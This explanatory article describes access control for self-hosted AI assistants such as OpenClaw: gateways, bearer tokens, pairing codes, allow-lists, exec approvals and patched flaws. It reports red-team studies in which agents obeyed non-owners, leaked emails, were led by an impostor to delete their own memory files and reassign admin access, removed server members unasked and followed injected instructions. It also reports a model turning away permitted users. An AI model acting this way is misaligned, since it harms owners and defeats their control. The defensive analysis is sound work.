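# Access control for personal AI assistants: who may give instructions, and how gateways and API keys are exposed

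## How a personal assistant receives instructions

A self-hosted personal AI assistant is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks and runs on its owner's computer or a server they rent. The owner usually talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Besides replying in text, it can read and change the owner's files, run commands, operate a web browser and send messages from the owner's accounts. Access control limits who can give the assistant instructions and what those instructions can make it do.

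The owner of a self-hosted assistant runs the server, pays for the model and decides what the assistant can access, and may never have run a server before. With a chatbot on a company's website, the company does all of this and visitors only type and read, even if the same model produces the answers. A self-hosted assistant also runs all the time and keeps its conversations, so text that reaches it on Monday can still affect what it does on Thursday. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a source of risk. In one of the paper's examples of everyday use, an owner asks for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list, and the assistant may then schedule the meetings and send the follow-up messages itself.

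OpenClaw, an open-source project, has the fullest public record of settings, flaws and incidents of any personal AI assistant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in the project's version history that its first README file, dated 24 November 2025, used the name Warelay. The software was later called Clawdbot, then became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after the AI company Anthropic raised a trademark objection. According to OpenClaw, it took its present name on 30 January. Guides and security notices from that winter may use any of the older names. The software changes often, and the defaults described here are those in its documentation in early December 2026.

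### The parts of the assistant

The central component is the gateway, a server program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* specifies one gateway per machine, which holds the connections to every chat app. For each app, the gateway has an adapter, which OpenClaw calls a channel. This is a piece of code that translates between the app's message format, such as Telegram's, and the gateway's own.

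The model usually runs remotely, at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The gateway sends the company the conversation and a provider key, the API key the company uses to grant access to a paid model and bill the owner. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with particular inputs. Software on the owner's side then carries out the request. Tools run shell commands, edit files, control a browser or send messages. A phone or second computer can also connect to the gateway as a "node" and give the assistant access to its camera, location or command line.

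The gateway also serves a control page, which the owner opens in a browser to chat with the assistant and manage it. The system keeps all its saved data in a folder named .openclaw in the owner's home directory. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the folder contains login credentials for the chat apps, databases with the model keys and full transcripts, and a settings file that may hold access tokens and the lists of permitted senders. The developers advise owners to assume that any file in the folder may contain a secret, and to set the folder's permissions so that no other user account on the machine can open it. Anyone who can edit the folder can change the rules on who may instruct the assistant, so the project treats them as a trusted operator, whatever the chat settings are.

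### From a Telegram message to a command

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. A bank clerk authenticates a customer by checking their passport, then checks whether that customer is authorised to withdraw money from a particular account. These checks are separate at several points on an instruction's path through the assistant.

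Suppose the owner is away from home and writes to the assistant's Telegram bot, "delete the old installers in my Downloads folder". Telegram's servers receive the text first. OpenClaw's *Telegram transports* explains that the gateway collects it by long polling by default. The gateway repeatedly requests new messages from Telegram over a connection that it opened itself, so the owner's machine doesn't have to be reachable from outside. It identifies itself with a bot token, a secret that Telegram issued for this bot. It saves each batch of messages to a queue on disk before confirming receipt, so that a crash does not lose the request.

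Next the adapter checks the sender. Each message carries its sender's account number, which the adapter compares with the owner's settings. Under the default described in OpenClaw's *Telegram access control*, a stranger who writes privately gets only a pairing code until the owner approves them. A stricter setting admits only the numbers on an allow-list. In a group, the default requires that the owner has listed the group and that the sender has permission. The bot also normally waits for a message that mentions it by name, but a mention doesn't verify who wrote the message. Most other chat adapters have equally cautious defaults, though OpenClaw's *Security* lists ClickClack among a few workplace apps where workspace membership is enough to get access.

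The gateway never receives the owner's Telegram password. It relies on Telegram to authenticate the sender and attach the right account number to the message, so anyone who sends a message from the owner's unlocked phone passes the check.

After the adapter admits a message, the gateway identifies which conversation it belongs to, discards duplicates and waits about a third of a second for more text. If the assistant is already busy, the new message by default steers the task in progress, according to OpenClaw's *Messages*. None of these steps checks access. The session key is a label that ties a message to a conversation. People have mistaken it for a credential and filed security reports, which the developers close because the key only routes messages.

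The gateway then passes the message to the model, along with earlier conversation and the available tools. At this step the owner can enforce authorisation by withholding tools from everybody, from one agent (a configured assistant with its own settings) or from a single sender. These restrictions are cumulative, so a tool denied at any level stays denied. One of the project's sample configurations removes the file-writing and file-editing tools from every private Telegram chat except one.

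Say the model replies with a tool call to delete four files. One possible check remains, which the project calls exec approvals. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* sets out five modes:

| Mode | What happens to a command on the owner's machine |
|---|---|
| deny | The gateway blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs only if it matches a list of permitted commands |
| ask | Listed commands run; for any other, the owner gets a prompt |
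| auto | Listed commands run; eligible others go to a review step that can allow them once, refuse them or refer them to a person |
| full | It runs without a prompt |

Commands on the gateway's own machine default to "full". On an unmodified installation, the installers therefore disappear and the owner gets a message saying so. Commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them, default to "deny".

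OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends the default settings as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted owner and does not accept them as a vulnerability by themselves. That is defensible for a machine with one user, but it makes access control depend almost entirely on the sender check near the start of the path, since no later step checks by default whether the sender should be allowed to delete files, for example. The developers describe the typical failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Stricter approvals at the last step give limited protection if the wrong people have already got in, because approvals are meant to catch accidents and, according to the developers, do not separate one user from another.

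### Three ways in

A chat message is the route most owners have in mind. The gateway also accepts direct connections, and these never meet the sender check.

A direct connection arrives at a port, a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive incoming traffic. Web servers normally use port 443, and OpenClaw's gateway uses 18789 unless the owner changes it. All of the gateway's clients connect through that one port, including the control page, the desktop app, the command-line program, any connected phones, and other programs that send the assistant work through an interface.

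The address the gateway listens on determines who can reach its port. Only programs on the same machine can reach the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, so the owner can open the control page in a browser on that machine but a neighbour on the same Wi-Fi cannot. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives loopback as the default for an ordinary installation. Inside a container, a packaged environment of the kind that Docker runs, the gateway listens on all of the container's addresses by default, because traffic from outside the container could not reach it otherwise. The gateway will not start on anything wider than loopback unless the owner has configured authentication.

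Clients usually authenticate with a bearer token, a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. OpenClaw generates one during setup, even for a gateway that only the local machine can reach. Apps and browsers that open a lasting connection also need one-time approval as a device. The owner gives this approval, but the gateway can grant it automatically when the connection comes directly from the same machine. Programs that use the ordinary web interface need only the token.

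OpenClaw's developers describe the token's access on that web interface as all-or-nothing. Anyone who holds the token can send the assistant work with the owner's authority, change settings and approve new devices, and requesting narrower rights does not reduce this access. Authenticating with the token therefore also grants full authorisation. Even a correctly configured Telegram allow-list does not stop someone who has the token and can reach the port.

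The third way in is a webhook, a web address that a platform calls to deliver an event, such as a customer's payment. Telegram can deliver messages by webhook instead of long polling. It then includes a secret in the header of each delivery, which the gateway checks before accepting the contents. The gateway's own token isn't used, and the message must still pass the sender check afterwards.

OpenClaw also has general-purpose webhooks that let other services start the assistant, which are off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks*. An owner who switches them on sets a separate token for them and can limit which agents they reach. Webhook calls don't come from a chat account, so there is no sender to check against an allow-list, and the token is the only authentication. Hermes Agent, a self-hosted assistant from the AI developer Nous Research, has somewhat stronger authentication.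 According to Nous Research's *Webhooks*, it validates a signature that the calling service computes from the message body and a shared secret. The signature authenticates the content as well as the caller, and the service never has to send the secret.

A webhook works only if the outside service can reach the gateway, which by default listens only on loopback. Many owners solve this with a reverse proxy, a server that receives traffic for another server and forwards it. For instance, the web server nginx might accept encrypted requests from the internet on port 443 and forward those for one path, /telegram-webhook, to port 18789 on the same machine. A proxy that forwards every path also exposes the control page and the API, because they share a port with Telegram deliveries. Since the proxy in this example runs on the owner's machine, a stranger's request reaches the gateway from a local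 address. The gateway therefore checks for the headers that proxies add to forwarded requests. Until the owner lists the proxy as trusted, the gateway rejects any forwarded request that relies on the gateway's own token or password. Telegram's deliveries still get through because the gateway checks them with their own secret.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories (published notices of a security flaw) that researchers filed against the software between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's direct connections had the most, with 121, followed by the chat adapters with 119. Together they made up just over half. The code that decides which commands may run came third, with 77. Of the 121 gateway flaws, 7 were critical and 47 high in severity. These counts come from an intense audit of a very young project, and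 they do not measure how often anyone broke in or how secure the current version is. They do suggest that the points where the software decides whom to let in were hard to build correctly.

### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

The checks described so far apply to whoever contacts the assistant. Prompt injection gets around them by placing instructions in content that the model reads. For example, an owner asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The owner's request passes every check because it comes from the right Telegram account, but the model receives the request and the email as text in the same input and may act on both.

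Jin and colleagues list email, web pages, shared documents, and messages that other people post in a public channel the assistant can see as ways instructions can reach it. Instructions can also come from skills, which are add-on instruction files, many of them from a public registry. Skills load into the model's input at the start of a session, and Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the software treats them as a trusted source.

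OpenClaw's developers count a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also gets past an access rule or a sandbox. This follows from how they order their defences. They first decide who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act and with which tools, and they assume throughout that somebody will manage to manipulate the model. For webhooks, OpenClaw wraps the text of an incoming event in safety markings by default, but the developers warn that this does not remove any of the agent's tools. They recommend giving outside material to a restricted agent. If that agent can read email but cannot run commands or send messages, an instruction hidden in an email may still distort its summary, but the agent has no tool for forwarding the email to anyone.

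## Deciding whom one assistant may serve

Before changing any settings, an owner needs to decide whether the assistant will serve the owner alone, a group of people who trust each other, or people who don't. OpenClaw supports one gateway for a single owner or a trusting group. It does not support a gateway shared by people who distrust each other, and its developers advise running a separate one for each.

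Owners can easily make this decision without noticing. Approving a pairing code for a partner, and later for a babysitter, takes a few seconds and feels like adding a contact to a phone. Unless the owner has set restrictions, the babysitter can then ask the assistant to do anything it could do for the owner.

### One trust boundary per gateway

A trust boundary is the line around the people and programs that share the same authority. OpenClaw's published trust model allows one boundary per gateway, preferably with its own machine, rented server or operating-system account. Within the boundary, everyone who can message an agent can use its tools.

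The gateway runs tool calls with its own permissions on the machine and with the owner's logins, no matter who sent the request. If a babysitter requests a document, the operating system opens it just as it would for the owner. An owner can withhold some tools from some senders, but the remaining tools still use the owner's accounts.

OpenClaw stores each conversation as a session, and agents have tools to list, read, search and send messages to sessions. By default these tools cover every session on the gateway, including other people's. A sandboxed agent can reach only its own session and those it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts. The developers close reports that call this access a vulnerability, because they assume that everyone on a gateway trusts everyone else. Teams can assign roles that limit what each teammate's direct connection may do, but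 the developers describe these roles as guardrails for collaboration that do not isolate users from one another.

The same assumption explains why the project's defences start with identity, then scope, and leave the model for last. Ordinary code enforces the rules on who may talk to the assistant and which tools it has, and applies them the same way however somebody words a request. An owner who only writes "obey nobody but me" in the assistant's instructions is relying on the model to enforce the rule.

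### The Agents of Chaos study

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents that took messages from people other than their owners. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), they set up six agents on isolated virtual machines and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and shared servers on Discord, a chat platform, with their owners and other researchers. They had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

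The agents did most of what non-owners asked. One researcher got two of them to list files, transfer data and run commands without their owner's involvement. Another complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash gave him 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine emails.

To test an agent called Jarvis, researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in its owner's mailbox. A non-owner asked for the Social Security number and Jarvis refused. When he asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it unredacted. He had no right to the information either way, so the refusal depended on how he worded the request, not on who he was.

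A researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash had already refused him, Ash noticed that his Discord user ID had not changed and refused again. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner because of his name and tone. At his request, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

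The agents also refused many requests. Jarvis would not alter stored emails, and others rejected fake system commands and instructions hidden in an image. Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, received the same request to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. That inconsistency is a problem if the model's refusals are the only protection for the owner's files against strangers.

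Shapira and colleagues ran an exploratory study to show that such failures can happen. They did not estimate failure rates for OpenClaw or the two models, and the rates can't be calculated from their results because they left some unsuccessful attempts unrecorded.

### Steinberger's reply

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, answered in the OpenClaw blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. He objected that the researchers had run the agents with administrator rights, disabled guardrails and no sandboxing, then presented the results as if this were the default setup. He wrote that he had built the product for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent with untrusted people shares its tools with them. He called this "the design, not a hidden auth bug." He advised groups and companies to split agents and credentials by trust boundary and to turn on sandboxing.

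The later version of the paper concedes much of this. It states that the setup departed from the default settings and from OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's chat channels. The original version, dated 23 February, did not mention those recommendations, but it did list unrestricted shell access among the researchers' own choices, so Steinberger overstates his case against the paper. His complaint about the press coverage is fairer. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, for example, blamed OpenClaw's default setup for having few guardrails and did not mention that the researchers had departed from it.

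The reply also holds for the attacks by strangers, because the default pairing step would have kept them out of private chats. A gateway that admitted only the owner's account number would have blocked the impostor posing as Chris, since changing a display name does not change the number.

The argument is less convincing about people whom the owner has let in. Commands on the gateway's own machine run without a prompt by default, so an approved family member has much of the shell access that the researchers had, even if no one has disabled a guardrail. Steinberger and the researchers largely agree that the agent does not reliably keep people apart. He sees this as a reason to give each agent one trusted user, while the researchers see it as a missing capability and argue that current agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively.

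An assistant with only one trusted user can still act against that user's wishes, because it deals with outsiders on the owner's behalf. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested OpenClaw as installed, with one simulated owner and a simulated world of businesses and acquaintances who wrote back. Some runs contained traps, such as an owner who seemed to want an email sent but had not approved it, or a private detail that could end up in a group thread. OpenClaw did something the owner had not agreed to in 46 of 174 trap runs, so it kept the owner's trust in 74%. It also passed 401 of 438 matched runs in which going ahead was the right choice, so excessive caution does not explain its successes in the trap runs. Three bare models with a one-sentence instruction kept the owner's trust in 59% to 75% of their runs.

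The researchers work for Wajo AI, which makes a competing assistant called Fo that scored 94%, and they acknowledge that OpenClaw had fewer tools in the test. Even so, their test answers the complaint about disabled guardrails better than *Agents of Chaos* could, and they still found about one violation in every four traps.

### Tests with several people giving instructions

An agent most often deals with several people at once in group chats. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. In a shared group, an outsider posted messages that mentioned the agent and asked for something harmful, such as forwarding a summary of the owner's inbox or transferring cryptocurrency. All 15 attempts succeeded on each of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The attacker's account had never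 paired with OpenClaw and could not message the agent privately.

The researchers traced much of this to the way OpenClaw passed text to the model, with a role marking where each piece came from. The gateway gave a group member's message the role "user", the same as the owner's, but marked an email the agent had fetched as a tool result. The model therefore had little basis for treating the outsider's request differently from the owner's. The test used version 2026.3.24 with the group policy set to "open", which lets any member instruct the agent. The current default for Telegram groups is stricter and would have blocked an unlisted member's message before it reached the model.

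Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, asked whether models can enforce access rules when they do know who is speaking. In one scenario the model guards a salary database that the HR director may consult and an engineer may not. Some simulated users lie about having permission. The benchmark scores both how well a model protects the data and how well it serves the people entitled to it:

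| Model | Privacy score (out of 100) | Utility score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but often failed people who had permission. GLM-5.3, which had the highest average across the whole benchmark, came closest to both protecting private information and serving those with permission. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, and a family's chat with its assistant may run for months. The 26 models tested do not include the newest ones, which may do better. Still, the researchers recommend checking permissions outside the model instead of relying on a prompt. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes software that does this by applying fixed privacy and authority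 rules to an agent with several users, and reports strong privacy on the same benchmark.

People can also cause each other trouble by accident. In *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one user of a shared agent explained that by "last year" she meant the past twelve months. The agent saved this and applied it to a later user who meant the calendar year, and who got a wrong answer with no warning. Across three datasets, such harmless conventions changed later users' results in 57% to 71% of runs. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers picked conventions and follow-up questions that were likely to clash, and used only GPT-4o, an older model. Cleaning each conversation before saving it cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one set of hospital records, where the agent also saved program code.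 Separate conversations are therefore useful even among people who trust each other completely.

### What a list of senders cannot check

An allow-list checks only whether a message came from an account the owner has approved. It doesn't check what the message contains or what the agent will read while carrying out the request, so it doesn't stop prompt injection.

Zhao and colleagues also measured this by planting instructions in an inbox and then, as the owner, asking the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply. The agent carried out the planted instructions in 2% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% on GPT-5.3-Codex, with the other three models in between. When the instructions were in a to-do list on the owner's machine, the rate ranged from 0% to 50%. These rates are much lower than the 100% for group messages, but the attacks didn't have to get past a sender check, because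 the owner made every request.

Text that an approved sender pastes into a chat may be more dangerous than the same text in an email. If a partner pastes in a message from a supposed travel agency and adds "can you sort this out?", the gateway passes all of it to the model as a user's message, the same role the successful group attacks had. *LivePI* did not test pasted text, so the size of this effect is unknown.

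Instructions can also change after the agent has read them, and no sender check runs when somebody edits a web page that the agent will read again. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for its Discord server with him and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on a public site where he could edit it, and he later added a list of banned members and "holidays" with rules for how the agent should behave. Ash refused to follow the holiday rules about half the time, but he reworded them after each refusal until it complied. Ash also removed people from the server and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

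Limits on tools still work after an injection has reached the model, because they apply to what the agent tries to do. Zhao and colleagues added a filter on incoming text and a set of rules that checked each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, these defenses stopped every attack in the test. They interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. The team had written the rules with these attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence that the defenses would stop attacks the team had not anticipated.

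### A household of four and a public group

Suppose Maya owns an assistant and wants to share it with her partner Tom and their children, Lena, 17, and Sam, 13. The assistant runs on a small computer at home and can access the family calendar, a shopping list and Maya's email. Maya would also like it to answer questions about fixtures in her football club's public Telegram group, which has 200 members.

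Maya first has to decide whether the four of them form one trust boundary. She can restrict what Sam's messages set off, but OpenClaw does not promise that these restrictions will stop a determined person on the same gateway. She is worried about accidents and curiosity, not attacks, so one gateway for the family is reasonable. The club's members are strangers, so she should keep them off it.

**Separate conversations.** Maya approves the other three as senders, which gives them private chats with the assistant. By default, all private messages go into one shared session. If Maya plans Tom's surprise party on Telegram and Tom asks on WhatsApp what is happening on Saturday, the model has the party plans in front of it when it answers him. The setting session.dmScope changes this, and OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* lists four values:

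| Value | Who shares a session |
|---|---|
| main (default) | Everyone who messages the assistant privately |
| per-peer | Nobody; each sender has one session across channels of the same type |
| per-channel-peer | Nobody; each sender has a separate session on each chat app |
| per-account-channel-peer | Nobody; as above, with a further split if the assistant has several accounts on one app |

OpenClaw recommends "per-channel-peer" for an assistant with several users. Maya would then have separate conversations on Telegram and WhatsApp, but she can join them with session.identityLinks. The installer keeps the shared default unless the owner has already chosen something else.

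These sessions only separate what the model reads by default. The session tools could still fetch Maya's conversation if Tom asked about it. She can prevent that by setting tools.sessions.visibility to "self". The value "agent" would not be enough, since all four use the same agent. A shell command could also read the transcripts, which are in the .openclaw folder on the same machine, so she also has to disable shell access for everyone but herself.

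Long-term memory is harder to divide. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) points out that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent control who may talk to the assistant but serve every conversation from one global memory. Liu proposes storing each fact with the set of people who were present when the assistant learned it, and using it later only if everyone in the conversation belongs to that set. The rule always counts the owner as present, so Tom's private chat includes both Maya and Tom. The party plans stay out of it because only Maya was present when the assistant learned them. Something Tom said in the family group could come up there, since both of them heard it. If the system cannot tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

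In 79 synthetic scenarios, Liu's system never gave the model a forbidden fact. As Liu acknowledges, this mainly confirms that the code follows the rule. The rule also favours the owner, so Maya alone would see everything, including what Tom told the assistant about her birthday present. OpenClaw's documented session and context settings include no equivalent, so for now the family should assume that the assistant may repeat what they tell it.

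**Fewer tools.** Maya keeps all the tools in her private chat. Tom and the children get the calendar and the shopping list, but not the shell, her email or the file-editing tools. This also limits the damage if Tom pastes in the travel agency's message, because the agent cannot forward Maya's invoices while working for him.

The family group chat needs a separate decision. According to OpenClaw, a private room of trusted people is a normal place for the "open" group policy, which lets any member instruct the assistant. But if Lena adds a friend to the group, the friend can also instruct it. Accepting instructions only from the four listed accounts avoids this. In the group, the assistant should have only the tools Maya would give Sam.

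If only Maya will use the assistant in the club group, she can keep it on the family gateway. She sets the group policy to "allowlist" and lists only her own account. Requiring people to mention the bot by name would not be enough, because any of the 200 members can type its name. OpenClaw checks the list before it looks for a mention, and replying to one of the bot's messages does not bypass the list.

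Other people's words can still reach the model when Maya replies to a stranger's post and asks the assistant "is this right?", because the gateway includes the post by default and may include earlier messages in the thread. The contextVisibility setting controls this extra context. With "allowlist", the model gets only text from permitted senders, so it would not see the post Maya is asking about. With "allowlist_quote", it also gets the one message she explicitly quoted, along with any instructions hidden in it. OpenClaw leaves it to owners to restrict this exposure and does not consider it a vulnerability by itself. Maya should also remove the email and calendar tools from this group, since everything the assistant posts there goes to 200 people.

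Maya's actual plan, to let club members ask about fixtures themselves, calls for a second gateway. Strangers would be able to message the assistant, and a list of approved senders can't help because the point is to admit everyone. A separate agent on the family gateway would not be a sufficient boundary either. Maya could narrow the session tools to keep the two agents apart, but OpenClaw offers that for agents with different roles and tells owners to use separate gateways against hostile users.

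The club's gateway should have its own bot account and provider key, and a single tool for reading the fixture list. It needs no shell, no memory of private chats and none of the family's passwords. Maya should also list herself as the only person allowed to give it slash commands, the short messages that control the assistant directly. Otherwise, if a channel's allow-list is empty or contains the wildcard "*", OpenClaw accepts those commands from practically anyone. With these limits, a successful injection could produce a wrong kick-off time or an embarrassing post, and run up a bill on the club's key.

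Maya might also need another gateway at home if she took in a lodger, or if Tom wanted help with confidential files from his employer, which the rest of the family has no right to see. If Sam seriously tried to read his sister's conversations, the family would no longer share one trust boundary, and tighter session settings would not restore it. Each new gateway should have its own machine or at least its own operating-system account. Two gateways under the same account can usually read each other's files, so a command run through the club's bot could open the family's transcripts and keys.

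## Choosing which message senders to admit

The owner of an OpenClaw gateway sets separate rules for which senders to admit in groups and in direct (private) messages. For direct messages, the owner sets dmPolicy to one of four values for each chat app.

### Four policies for direct messages

Under "pairing", the default, a stranger who messages the assistant gets a short code, and the gateway does not process the message until the owner approves the sender. Neither side has to know an account number in advance, because the gateway records it from the message. However, replying to strangers confirms to them that the assistant exists, and the owner can approve the wrong person.

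The "allowlist" policy admits only the account numbers in the allowFrom setting and blocks everyone else without offering a pairing code. OpenClaw recommends it for a Telegram bot with one owner. It keeps the list in the settings file and sends the owner no requests that they could approve by mistake. The owner must find the numbers first. On Telegram, they can leave the policy on "pairing", message the bot and copy their user ID from its reply. Public lookup bots also report IDs, but they are less private.

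The "open" policy lets anybody write to the assistant, but only if allowFrom contains the wildcard "*". If the list contains only particular numbers, the gateway admits only those. The policy suits a bot meant for the public, such as the football club's fixture bot. On an assistant with a shell, it would let any Telegram user who found or guessed the bot's name run commands on the owner's machine.

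"disabled" ignores direct messages altogether. It suits an assistant that works only in a group.

### Pairing step by step

Suppose Maya has kept the default and Tom writes to her Telegram bot for the first time. The adapter doesn't find his account number among the admitted senders, so the gateway stores a request and replies with an eight-character code. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code expires after an hour. If Tom writes again within that hour, he does not get a new one.

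Each of the assistant's accounts on a chat app can have at most three requests waiting, and the gateway ignores further ones until a place is free. This limit keeps strangers from flooding Maya's list, but three strangers can also keep Tom from getting a code for up to an hour. Maya can dismiss their requests or add Tom's number to allowFrom herself. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wwfp-w96m-c6x8* (2026), versions before 2026.3.31 counted the three requests across all accounts on the same app, so strangers writing to one bot could block requests to another.

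Maya can approve Tom on the control page, which shows each request with the sender's ID and other details. She can instead run the command "openclaw pairing approve telegram" followed by the code. Dismissing a request does not block the sender, who can ask again.

If the assistant has no command owner yet, approving a sender from the command line also makes that sender the command owner, who can restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve shell commands. Later approvals only allow the sender to send direct messages. Maya should therefore approve her own account before Tom's, or name herself as command owner in the settings. On the control page, making a sender the command owner is a separate checkbox.

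The gateway stores requests and approvals in a database at .openclaw/state/openclaw.sqlite. Each approval applies to one account on one chat app, so approving Tom on Telegram does not admit him on WhatsApp. Older versions used separate files, which current gateways ignore until the owner imports them with "openclaw doctor --fix". Because allowFrom is in the settings file, an owner has to check both that file and the database to see everyone the assistant admits.

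If the assistant's shell commands run under the owner's account, an injected instruction could make it add a sender to the database. Nous Research documents a similar gap in Hermes Agent, where the file-editing tools cannot change the approvals folder but terminal commands can overwrite it.

### Matching the code to the person

The codes use capital letters and digits without 0, O, 1 and I, which people confuse. That leaves 32 characters, so there are 32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ possible codes, about 1.1 trillion. Suppose an attacker could try 1,000 codes a second for a full hour while three requests were waiting. If the gateway picks codes at random, the chance of hitting one of them would be

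3 × 3,600,000 / 1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. In practice strangers cannot try codes at all, because only someone with access to the gateway's machine or an administrator's session can enter one. A person with that access could approve anyone without guessing.

Maya is more likely to make the mistake of approving someone else's request. Suppose Tom phones to say he has messaged the bot, and she sees a request from "Tom" in the list. It may be from an impostor, because anyone can choose that display name. If she asks Tom to read out his code and enters it, she won't approve an impostor's request, because the impostor received a different code. On the control page, she can compare ID numbers instead, because the bot's reply shows Telegram users their own ID.

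Tom should give Maya the code in person or by phone. Otherwise, a stranger could write to the bot, receive a valid code and send it to Maya from an account that looks like Tom's. If she approved the code, she would admit the stranger.

### Which groups, and who in them

Groups need more checks because the people in them change and the owner may not control who joins. On WhatsApp the assistant uses the owner's own account, as OpenClaw's *Groups* explains, so it can see every group the owner belongs to, including the school parents and the neighbours. OpenClaw checks a group message in this order:

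1. **Group policy.** "disabled" drops the message, "allowlist" (the default) sends it on to the lists, and "open" lets any member of an accepted group instruct the assistant.
2. **Group.** The group's ID must be in a setting called groups. Under the default policy, an empty list blocks every group.
3. **Sender.** The sender's account number must be in groupAllowFrom. If the owner has not set that list, OpenClaw uses allowFrom instead.
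4. **Mention.** The message must mention the bot, unless the owner has turned this rule off for the group.

Owners often confuse the groupAllowFrom and groups lists. On Telegram, groupAllowFrom takes people's numeric IDs, while the group's own ID, which is negative, belongs under groups. On Signal, groupAllowFrom also accepts a group's ID. This is more forgiving but also more dangerous, because it admits the group's members without listing them individually.

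The mention rule mostly keeps the assistant from replying when it isn't mentioned. On most apps, replying to one of its messages counts as a mention. If the owner has not set any name patterns, OpenClaw derives them from the agent's name, so an assistant called Max may answer when an admitted member is talking about a person called Max. OpenClaw does not enforce the rule if the app cannot detect mentions and the owner has set no patterns.

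In an accepted group, the gateway also stores messages that do not mention the bot, and the model may read them as context when somebody next mentions it. On Telegram, setting historyLimit to 0 turns this off.

### Why approval for private chats should stop there

When Maya approves Tom's code, she agrees to a conversation between Tom and the assistant. In a group, everyone can read the answers. If Tom asked about Saturday in a club group, the assistant could show the family calendar to 200 members, even if nobody meant harm. Group requests also include other people's words, in quotes and earlier messages. If Maya's approval carried over to groups, it would apply to every group she accepted later, even after she had forgotten the code.

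OpenClaw therefore uses pairing approvals only for direct messages, and has treated this as a security boundary on Telegram since version 2026.2.25. However, the fallback in the third check is easy to miss. If Maya adds Tom to allowFrom and leaves groupAllowFrom unset, he can instruct the assistant in every group she has accepted, which pairing him would not have allowed.

### Who may use commands

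OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes two lists for slash commands. If the owner sets commands.allowFrom, only the people on it may use commands. Otherwise, anyone admitted through an allow-list or pairing can use the ordinary ones. The second list, commands.ownerAllowFrom, controls who may use owner-only commands. It does not admit anyone to a chat, so the owner's number must also be on the chat's allow-list. Commands that run shell code, edit the settings or manage plugins are off by default, but the command to restart the gateway is on.

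Several flaws, since patched, gave command rights to the wrong people. Before version 2026.2.23, if an owner put a chat room's ID in commands.allowFrom, the people in that room got command rights, according to *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759*, an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. Before version 2026.4.21, a "*" in the sender list on some channels could make any stranger count as a command owner if the real owner had not named one, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44991* (2026). Strangers could then use commands such as /config and /debug.

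The order of the checks also matters. The adapter for the Chinese chat app QQ ran some slash commands before checking allowFrom, so blocked senders could still use those commands. Version 2026.4.27 fixed this, according to *CVE-2026-53834* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

### When an empty list admitted everyone

OpenClaw has an optional plugin for BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessage. Before version 2026.2.22, the plugin could admit strangers under the "pairing" or "allowlist" setting if the owner had left allowFrom empty. OSV's *GHSA-jwf4-8wf4-jf2m* (2026) explains the cause of this flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-22170.

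The plugin used "pairing" by default. When a message arrived, the plugin passed the sender and the list of admitted senders to a shared OpenClaw function, which returned "true", meaning allowed, if the list was empty. On an account with no listed senders, a stranger's message could therefore go through without a code or an approval. The same happened under "allowlist". An owner was unlikely to notice, because their own test message was answered as expected.

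The developers rated the flaw as medium because the plugin is optional and a stranger had to reach the particular Apple account, which few people know in a typical home setup. They said the risk is higher where the agent has broad tools. OpenClaw's agent has them by default, so the rating depends mostly on the account's address staying private.

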